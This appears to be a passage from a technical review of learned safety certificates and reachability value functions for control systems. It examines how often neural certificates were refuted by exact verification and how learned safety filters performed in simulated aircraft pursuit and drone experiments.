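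An engineer with a 13-variable quadrotor and a value network of 1,500 neurons can currently bound the share of failing states but has no demonstrated way to prove that the whole region contains none. A proof would require a much smaller network or a simpler model, either of which may shrink the safe set or make the proof less relevant to the real vehicle.

Another option is to cover fewer states in each proof, as Li and colleagues did with small balls of starting states for their 12-variable drone race. A drone in flight can use such a check to determine whether its present state is safe, but the check doesn't guarantee in advance that a state reached by another route will pass.

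## Certificates that turned out to be wrong

Some learned certificates turn out to be invalid when researchers check them exactly or compare them with a known solution. The consequences can range from a violated certificate condition on a system that never comes near danger to a vehicle crash despite a value function that classifies almost every state correctly. Some errors come from training, others from the checking method or from a change in the system after the certificate was finished.

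### Seven of 24 networks refuted

Ren and colleagues tested 24 ReLU networks on four systems without a control input and refuted seven. Two of seven networks failed for the system with two state variables, one of six for the system with three variables, two of seven for four variables, and two of four for six variables. All seven failed on invariance, because at some boundary state the system moves out of the declared set.

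The networks came from the public training code of Zhao and colleagues, which trains on sampled states. Ren and colleagues report neither the final training losses nor any sampled test, so it is unclear whether the seven networks would have passed such a test. Zhang and colleagues list the code's default settings in *Exact Verification*. These settings require no margin on the derivative condition, so a network can satisfy the condition at every training state and violate it between those states.

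Six of the 13 networks with two hidden layers failed, compared with one of the 11 with a single layer. With so few networks, the difference could be due to chance. Larger networks also did not always do worse. For the three-variable system, the network with two layers of 64 neurons failed and the one with two layers of 96 passed.

None of these failures could have led to an accident. In all four systems, the state space is a box in which every variable ranges from −3 to 3. The system starts within 0.2 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a ball of radius 1 around the corner where every variable equals 3. Every variable is above 2 in the part of the ball inside the box, and the equations of all four systems make every variable fall there. The state therefore moves away from the corner, and no run that starts elsewhere in the box can enter the unsafe ball.

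The learning task was also easy. The function 4 minus the sum of the squared variables is a valid certificate for all four systems, because the distance from the origin always shrinks at a radius of 2. Training on samples still failed to produce a valid certificate in seven of 24 attempts.

In the six-variable system, every state moves in a straight line towards the origin, so an invariant set must contain the whole line from each of its states to the origin. The two refuted sets did not, so each must have had a dent, a hole or a detached part. A run can leave such a set while getting steadily further from the unsafe ball.

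Refuting a network took little time once the program had found the boundary pieces. For the larger of the two refuted six-variable networks, finding 7,728 pieces took 8.6 hours, and the search for a violation took 13 seconds. Ren and colleagues do not report the violating states or the sizes of the violations. The omission matters a little because the optimiser uses rounded numbers, so a violation of one part in a billion could be a numerical error.

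They also ran Zhang and colleagues' earlier program on the same networks. It passed five of the 17 valid networks and none of the seven invalid ones. It returned "unknown" for 13 networks, nine valid and four invalid, and ran out of memory on the other six. A failed proof was therefore weak evidence that a certificate was wrong.

### Unfinished training and deliberate failures

The two networks that Zhang and colleagues rejected in their main experiments failed for the simpler reason that the team had stopped training them early, after three passes through the data for the five-neuron network and five for the ten-neuron one. In both cases the boundary ran into the unsafe region. The overlap is visible in a plot, and because it has an area, random sampling could find it too. These networks show that the program can reject a bad candidate, but not how often networks fail when their training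 is finished.

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks for the spacecraft problem and report that the tanh network "exhibited a safety violation". This third failure is harder to interpret because they do not say how they found the violation or whether a simulated run failed.

Cao and colleagues report a case in which the certificate was invalid and some runs were also unsafe. They trained a controller and a barrier function for a two-variable oscillator with small random disturbances. The barrier function must not rise on average. At the state (0.79, −0.32), they divided the possible disturbances into 400 cells and bounded the barrier network's output over each. The current value is at most 0.1266 and the expected next value is at least 0.1328, so the function rises by at least 4.9% on average, which disproves the certificate under the model used to train it.

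The counterexample concerns the average change over a single step, so it alone would not have revealed that 43% of the simulated runs left the safe set. These exits show that the controller was also unsafe, at least from many of the starting states. Cao and colleagues needed an invalid certificate to test their runtime monitor, and they write that finding a valid one for this system is difficult and was unnecessary for their purpose. The high exit rate therefore does not indicate how learned controllers usually perform.

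### Value functions compared with the exact solution

Givens and colleagues, who developed ConDR, made the most detailed comparison for reachability value functions. They trained each value function with four methods, using networks of the same size: DeepReach, MADR (which adds labels from simulated control against a disturbance), ConDR, and ConDR with MADR's labels.

Givens and colleagues used four test problems, two of which have a reference solution. In both, one aircraft tries to avoid another that pursues it. The first version describes their relative position and heading with three state variables, and its reference solution was computed on a grid with 81 points per axis. The second describes the same game with six variables, the absolute position and heading of each aircraft, so the three-variable solution still applies. They trained each method five times on the first version and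 three times on the second, with different random starting weights.

The table gives average results. The first error rate is a share of the truly unsafe states, and the second is a share of the truly safe states. The last two rows give the share of sampled points where the function violates an inequality that would guarantee it never overestimates safety.

| | DeepReach | MADR | ConDR | ConDR with MADR |
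|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, 3 variables | 0.22% | 2.66% | 0.09% | 1.72% |
| Unsafe states classified as safe, 6 variables | 1.23% | 1.96% | 0.06% | 0.23% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, 3 variables | 0.59% | 0.21% | 0.71% | 0.20% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, 6 variables | 0.32% | 0.40% | 0.65% | 0.52% |
| Points violating an inequality, 3 variables | 25% | 49% | 1% | 11% |
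| Points violating an inequality, 6 variables | 52% | 50% | 3% | 11% |

On the nine-variable and 13-variable problems, DeepReach and MADR violated an inequality at 48% or 49% of points and ConDR at 3%.

These violations rule out a proof, but their rates do not measure the danger because they count every violation, however small. Even a nearly perfect network would violate the inequality at about half of all points if its tiny errors were as often positive as negative. In the three-variable problem, DeepReach violated the inequality at a quarter of all points but misclassified only one unsafe state in 450.

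A single accuracy score can also mislead. Givens and colleagues measured how well each learned unsafe set overlapped the true one. In the three-variable problem, the combined method scored best, at 0.963, and ConDR scored worst, at 0.929. Yet the combined method labeled unsafe states as safe about 19 times as often as ConDR did. The overlap score doesn't reflect this difference because it treats those errors the same as false alarms.

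Even ConDR, with its low average, varied between training runs. Four of its five networks for the three-variable problem had no false safe states on the grid, so the average of 0.09% comes entirely from the fifth. That network must have misclassified about 0.45% of the unsafe states, twice DeepReach's average. A team that trains only one network cannot tell from these averages whether its network has false safe states.

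### Collisions from safe starts

Givens and colleagues then used each value function in a switching filter. The aircraft flew straight until the learned value reached zero, when the filter took over. The researchers did 400 runs per trained network, starting from states that the reference solution classifies as safe and using the same starting states for every method. The pursuer either turned towards the other aircraft as fast as it could or followed a worst-case strategy computed from a separate DeepReach network.

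| Filter | 3 variables, simple pursuer | 3 variables, learned pursuer | 6 variables, simple pursuer | 6 variables, learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| ConDR with MADR | 7.7% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |

These collisions occurred in simulation, and those in the first column were avoidable, because ConDR avoided a collision from every start. DeepReach's 4.6% therefore cannot be due to starts that the reference solution had wrongly classified as safe. ConDR had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which only shows, at 95% confidence, that its collision rate is below about 0.15% for that pursuer and that distribution of starts.

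In the six-variable version, ConDR misclassified only 0.06% of the unsafe states but still collided in 7.8% of runs against the learned pursuer. The game is the same as in the three-variable version, so the physics is no harder. The collisions may be partly because the filter steers by the gradient, which can point to the wrong turn even where the classification is correct. Runs also concentrate on the boundary, where errors are more common than in a uniform sample.

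In the three-variable problem, the DeepReach and MADR filters avoided all collisions once Givens and colleagues made them intervene earlier by raising the threshold to at least 0.03. The two filters then intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR's did at a threshold of zero.

DeepReach's average of 4.0% against the learned pursuer has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points across five networks, so some training runs must also have produced much better networks than others. Testing only one of the good networks could have made the method look almost flawless.

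Givens and colleagues added and removed ConDR's components to find out which one prevents collisions. Adding only the built-in limit that keeps the learned value below the current safety margin reduced DeepReach's collision rate from 4.6% to 1.9%. With ConDR's other components but without this limit, the rate rose to 9.0%, so a one-sided training loss is not enough to make a filter safer.

The larger systems have no reference solution, so Givens and colleagues chose starts at some distance from the unsafe set without knowing whether every collision was avoidable. With three vehicles and nine state variables, 15.5% of runs without a filter ended in a collision, compared with 12.6% with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR. Since the starts were the same, the collisions in at least 8.4% of DeepReach runs were avoidable. For the 13-variable quadrotor, the DeepReach filter intervened in only 0.6% of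 time steps and reduced the collision rate only from 8.5% to 8.1%. ConDR reduced it to 5.2%.

Givens and colleagues chose the problems, the training length and ConDR's safety margin, and they had an interest in ConDR doing well. They ran MADR and DeepReach from MADR's released code, which makes the comparison fairer, but more training or different settings might have improved either one. The error rates apply to these trained networks and are not fixed properties of the three methods.

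### Checks that can pass an invalid certificate

A faulty check can be worse than none because engineers will trust its result. Some verifiers assign a ReLU unit a slope of 0 or 1 at its kink and then apply the theorem for smooth functions. Ren and colleagues object that this theorem requires a continuous gradient.

The diamond-shaped set of Zhang and colleagues, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, shows what can go wrong at its top corner, where the system leaves the set under any control. Whether a check with an assumed slope notices this depends on how the network represents |x₁|. One way is to add two ReLU units:

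|x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁).

If both units have the same assumed slope at x₁ = 0, their contributions cancel. The control then appears to have no effect on h at the corner, h falls at a rate of 5, and the check correctly rejects the candidate. Another way is to write

|x₁| = 2 max(0, x₁) − x₁.

With an assumed slope of 0, this expression has slope −1 at the corner. A push of at least 5 to the right then appears to keep h from falling, so the check accepts the candidate. The two networks compute the same function, and the set is invalid in both cases.

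The gap is less serious when the controller is fixed and continuous. In that case, a program that allows for both possible slopes of every switching unit covers all the pieces that Ren and colleagues' own theorem requires, so its result can be correct even if the published argument for it is incomplete. Ren and colleagues do not name a certificate that wrongly passed such a check.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a safety filter based on the invalid diamond certificate. They designed a standard controller to bring the system from (0, 0.1) to the origin, then added the filter. At the diamond's top corner, the filter had no valid control to choose, and the run ended in a safety violation.

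For comparison, they trained a second function, which passed their program and kept the same run safe. But their description of it appears to contradict itself. The system must stay within a distance of 3 from the origin, and they say the function's boundary includes the state (−0.19, 2.91). In their equations, x₂ changes at the rate −x₁ + 5x₂. Since x₁ cannot exceed 3 inside the permitted disc, x₂ grows at a rate of at least 11.5 from that state. The system therefore leaves the disc in less than a hundredth of a second under any control, so no valid certificate can declare the state safe.

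A misprint is the most likely explanation, because swapping the two coordinates removes the contradiction. If the coordinates and equations are correct, the program accepted an invalid function. The successful run from (0, 0.1) is too far from the state in question to show which is true.

Zhang and colleagues' program relies on local optimisers, which are another possible source of false proofs. For nonlinear systems, Ren and colleagues ran an optimiser first and then dReal. The optimiser found no violation in 12 networks, and dReal proved all 12 valid, so trusting the optimiser would have caused no error in this experiment. However, these systems had no control input, and searching for a violation is harder when the program must also rule out every allowed control.

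Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof, as Peruffo and colleagues found with sum-of-squares software. Cao and colleagues used this kind of software to construct the valid certificate in one of their tests, a polynomial of degree 10, but they do not report checking it exactly. Their other valid certificate, B = x² for a system with one state variable, can be checked by hand, since its expected change is −x⁴(2 − x²), which is never positive in the safe set.

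### Valid for one model, false for another

Cao and colleagues also give a counterexample for the certificate that they deliberately invalidated by adding a random push to the system. The system is an oscillator with two state variables that starts within 0.1 of the origin and must stay within 1 of it. The push adds between 0 and 0.45 to the rate of change of the second variable. The degree-10 certificate is false for the new system because its expected value increases at the state (−0.07, 0.30), from 0.1986 to 0.2032 after one step with the push.

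Every simulated run nevertheless stayed in the safe set, probably because, according to the equations, the average push moves the oscillator's resting point only from the origin to about (−0.28, 0), which is still stable and well inside the safe set. The old certificate has a higher value where the system drifts, but the system is no closer to failure in practice. After Cao and colleagues retrained the barrier function for the new system, their monitor raised no more alarms.

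In experiments by Givens and colleagues, a wrong model caused collisions. They made the pursuer faster and the other aircraft slower by the same percentage, while the filter still assumed the original speeds. They trained versions of ConDR with safety margins of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Each version kept its original collision rate until the relative change in speed was about as large as its margin, or roughly 5% for a margin of 0.05. With no margin, ConDR deteriorated almost as quickly as DeepReach. Larger margins made the learned unsafe set less accurate, roughly in proportion to their size.

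### Why there is no overall failure rate

About 29% of the 24 learned certificates that Ren and colleagues tested were wrong, but this is not an estimate of how often learned certificates are wrong in general, because the networks were not a random sample. Ren and colleagues chose the systems and network sizes to demonstrate a method that can both prove and refute certificates, and if every network had passed, the experiment would have shown only that the method can prove them. Even for a random sample of 24, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 51%.

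Other experiments give very different rates. In Ren and colleagues' tests, 17 of 24 networks trained on samples were valid. In *SEEV*, only one of 24 networks trained without counterexamples passed verification. Averaging these results would be misleading because the systems, training methods and stopping rules all differed, and a network can fail verification and still be valid.

Some published papers also make invalid certificates look more common than they are, and others make them look rarer. Papers that introduce a verifier or a monitor need some invalid certificates to show that it works, which is why Zhang and colleagues stopped training early and Cao and colleagues invalidated a certificate on purpose. Papers that introduce a training method mostly present the networks that succeeded. A repair loop may discard many invalid candidates before it produces a valid one, and nobody counts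 the discarded ones as failures of published certificates.

In nearly all the cases above, researchers refuted networks they had trained themselves. The second function in Zhang and colleagues' diamond experiment is the exception, because they had presented it as verified, though a misprint may have caused the failure. The refutations therefore do not show how often a certificate that its authors considered finished would fail an independent check.

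"Failure" also means different things in different studies. Ren and colleagues counted networks with at least one violation, while Givens and colleagues counted misclassified states and collisions. Even one violation in a harmless place makes a certificate invalid, so the share of invalid certificates can be high while the collision rate is zero. To estimate either rate for the whole field, researchers would have to collect finished certificates regardless of outcome and check every one.
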